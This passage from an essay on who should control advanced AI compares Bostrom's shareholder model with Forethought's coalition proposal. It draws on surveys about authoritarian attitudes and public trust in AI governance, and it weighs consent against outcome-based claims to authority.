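| Shareholders worldwide, with one vote per share | 0.90–0.92 |
| Everyone in the world equally | 0 |

Only the figures for all Americans and for shareholders with one vote per share come from Bostrom. The others were calculated using the same measure.

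### What the calculation misses

The founders in this example would have more power than their score suggests. A group with just over half of the votes can win every ordinary decision if its members vote together, so the other shareholders would own part of the company but have little say.

Many shareholders also never vote themselves. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also let a few people decide for them. But citizens elect a representative to govern, whereas most savers choose a fund for its costs and returns. Savers who dislike how a fund votes can sell, but they then lose their influence while the fund manager stays in place.

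More seriously, the Gini coefficient leaves out people's rights against whoever rules them. An American who voted for the losing candidate still has a right to a fair trial, and the government cannot take away her citizenship because she is poor. A shareholder has a right to dividends and a vote, but these don't protect her if the company puts her under surveillance. Someone with strong legal rights and no vote might be safer than someone with one vote in a billion and no rights, yet the Gini coefficient would rank the second person higher.

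Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person, since the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, but argues that they would have even less under an American project. He adds that governments or charities could buy shares for them, and he expects taxes on the company to spread the benefits more widely. This is a reasonable defence of how his model would distribute money, but it is less convincing about control, because a welfare payment funded by taxes on the company gives the recipient no vote in it.

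### From one ruler to eight billion people

Forethought instead measures representation by counting tenfold increases in the number of people represented. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gives eight such increases, while going from the hundreds of millions in a coalition of democracies to all eight billion people adds only about one more. On this view, avoiding dictatorship matters much more than choosing a global body over a coalition.

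The Gini coefficient leads to almost the opposite conclusion. It is almost 1 when one person has control and still 0.99 when a hundred million people share control equally, so nearly all of the improvement comes from including everyone else. The results differ because the Gini coefficient gives equal weight to each person rather than, as Forethought does, to each tenfold increase in the number of people.

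Whether to count the people represented individually or in orders of magnitude depends on the purpose of representation. Forethought wants many moral views represented, so that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful and different groups have to compromise. The first few thousand people probably contribute more to this than the last few billion. But if everyone has a right to a say in who governs them, more than seven billion people outside the coalition would be denied it, and counting in orders of magnitude understates that loss.

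Even on its own terms, Forethought's argument puts too much weight on numbers. All nine founding countries are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. An assembly of a thousand people chosen at random from the whole world might have more varied moral views than the 760 million people in those nine countries. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments votes, but such an assembly could include people from their countries without doing so.

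Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally would have no representatives in either a coalition or a global body, because they are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. But if that makes the difference between the two bodies unimportant, it makes the difference between a dictator and a coalition unimportant too. It is also a poor reason to exclude living people, who can say what they want.

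The people left out may have the most to lose. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that companies are building this technology mainly in the Global North, while its effects will fall disproportionately on vulnerable countries elsewhere, including those with weak state institutions. If a coalition promised these countries benefits, that alone would not give them a say.

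Forethought also considers a coalition more feasible, and other countries would have even less say if the United States built AGI alone. That may be a good reason for them to accept a coalition, but it does not make the coalition more representative.

### Support for strongman rule

Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which, it says, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern their country. It puts the figure at 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

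Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports that median support for rule by a strong leader or the military was 31% across 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The article does not contain the 64% figure or any average for likely coalition members. For a strong leader alone, Pew Research Center (2024) found a median of 26%, and majorities rejected the idea in all but five countries.

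Forethought does not explain in its note how it calculated its own averages, but it may have weighted each country by population. With that weighting, India, which has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, would alone contribute about 35 of the 64 percentage points. A weighted average would be relevant to a world body with one vote per person, while the median is more relevant to one with equal votes for each country. Until someone publishes the calculation, the 64% is weak evidence.

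Pew's findings generally support Forethought, since support for authoritarian rule was higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones. But it was also high among some groups in likely coalition members. In South Korea, 49% of people on the political right supported it, as did 47% of people with below-median incomes in Britain. Opinions also change with who is in power. According to Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026), more Democrats than Republicans supported such leaders in 2023, under Joe Biden, before Republican support rose under Donald Trump. This matters for a coalition in which the United States would have most of the votes.

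These answers also don't show that people want to abolish democracy. In a Pew survey discussed in Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy*, 23% of people approved of both representative democracy and a strong leader. When Pew asked people in the 24 countries what would improve their democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. An Indian who wants a strong leader for India has no reason to want a foreign leader to rule the whole world.

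Surveys about world government provide more direct evidence. Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* reports a survey of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the question did not specify what kind it would be and the analysis gave every country equal weight. Their summary on EJIL: Talk!, *New Oxford/Dublin research*, reports overwhelming majorities in various countries for a democratic world government that deals with global problems such as climate change. Respondents did not have to give anything up to support this, and they might feel differently if it meant giving up their own country's AI. Still, these results make it hard to assume that most people would reject global democracy or use it to install a dictator.

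### Whether anyone asked the public

The newsletter Obsolete raises the more basic objection that nobody voted on whether to build AGI, and that a democratic process would begin with that question. Instead, companies ask the public how their AI should behave. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, for example, gathered suggestions for Claude's constitution from about 1,000 Americans, but the company decides whether to use such advice. Dario Amodei has suggested that representative governments might have input into the constitution, but he said he would not do this now because legislatures are so slow.

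AI companies could reply that nobody held a referendum on electricity or the internet either, but the makers of those technologies did not expect them to replace human labour in general or put one company in a position to rule. If Amodei is right that legislatures are too slow, that could equally be a reason for the companies to wait.

Obsolete also claims that no public would vote for AGI, which is less certain. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. But they did want to slow it down, and the poll asked about AI in general, not a machine that could do everyone's job. The result of a referendum on AGI might depend on whether the question mentioned jobs or China.

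### Whom people trust to control AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the survey that most directly addresses who should hold the role. In March and April 2025, the researchers asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who gave a more definite answer, over half chose a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The US government and private companies each had moderate support.

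Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents who chose it may have meant that they trusted nobody with such power. The survey also did not distinguish a coalition of democracies from a global consortium, since a "multinational partnership" could be either.

Americans' answers varied with their views of AI safety and of China. On a ten-point scale, each extra point of support for monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14%. Public support for an international project might therefore fall during a crisis with China, when such a project could be most useful.

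Other surveys also show little enthusiasm for leaving companies in charge. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked Americans who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations came first and AI companies fourth. National government agencies were a very close second, so the results don't show a clear preference for international control.

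In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people in seven countries evaluate policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature affects people's choices. People generally preferred public regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. But a person who wants international rules for AI companies may not want an international body to build and control the AI.

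Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it will do this well. In early 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). That May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Large majorities also thought AI companies were seeking more power.

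Outside the United States, people disagree about which power to trust. In Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), a median of 43% across 12 mostly middle-income countries trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than the other two. In 2025, people in a different group of 25 countries tended to trust the European Union most and China least. Because the countries differ, these results don't show that opinion moved towards China.

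These results are a problem for both an American project and a coalition of America's allies, because many people outside them would trust China more. They also do not show that a global consortium would be popular. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own government more than any of the three powers, and in a consortium each government would have to share control.

Few people seem likely to accept an AI ruler. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86% of likely voters, including more than 80% of Democrats and of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An AI that ruled permanently could not have such a switch. The institute campaigns for AI safety, though, and hardly anyone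 would object to an off switch when asked about it in isolation.

These polls are evidence of what people might agree to, but answering a poll isn't giving consent. Most of them also covered only Americans, who can't consent for the rest of the world.

### Whether good results could replace consent

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Pilots have reason to avoid collisions, for example, and they avoid more of them by obeying air traffic control. If a superintelligent AI or a very competent company were as reliable about war and poverty, people might have a similar reason to obey it.

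The philosopher David Estlund replied to arguments of this kind that knowing better does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that gives her no right to lock the patient's kitchen. People also need to be able to tell whether the authority does better. They can judge airline safety by counting crashes, but a holder of advanced AI could control most of the information about its own performance. If the results were bad, the holder would lose its claim to rule but might still keep its power.

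Good results justify acting without consent in an emergency better than they justify keeping control afterward. Someone may pull a stranger out of the path of a car without asking, but this gives the rescuer no right to decide where the stranger lives. Similarly, if only one company or government could stop a dangerous AI, it could reasonably do so without a vote. If it was still in control a year later, when there had been time to ask people, it would need their consent to stay.
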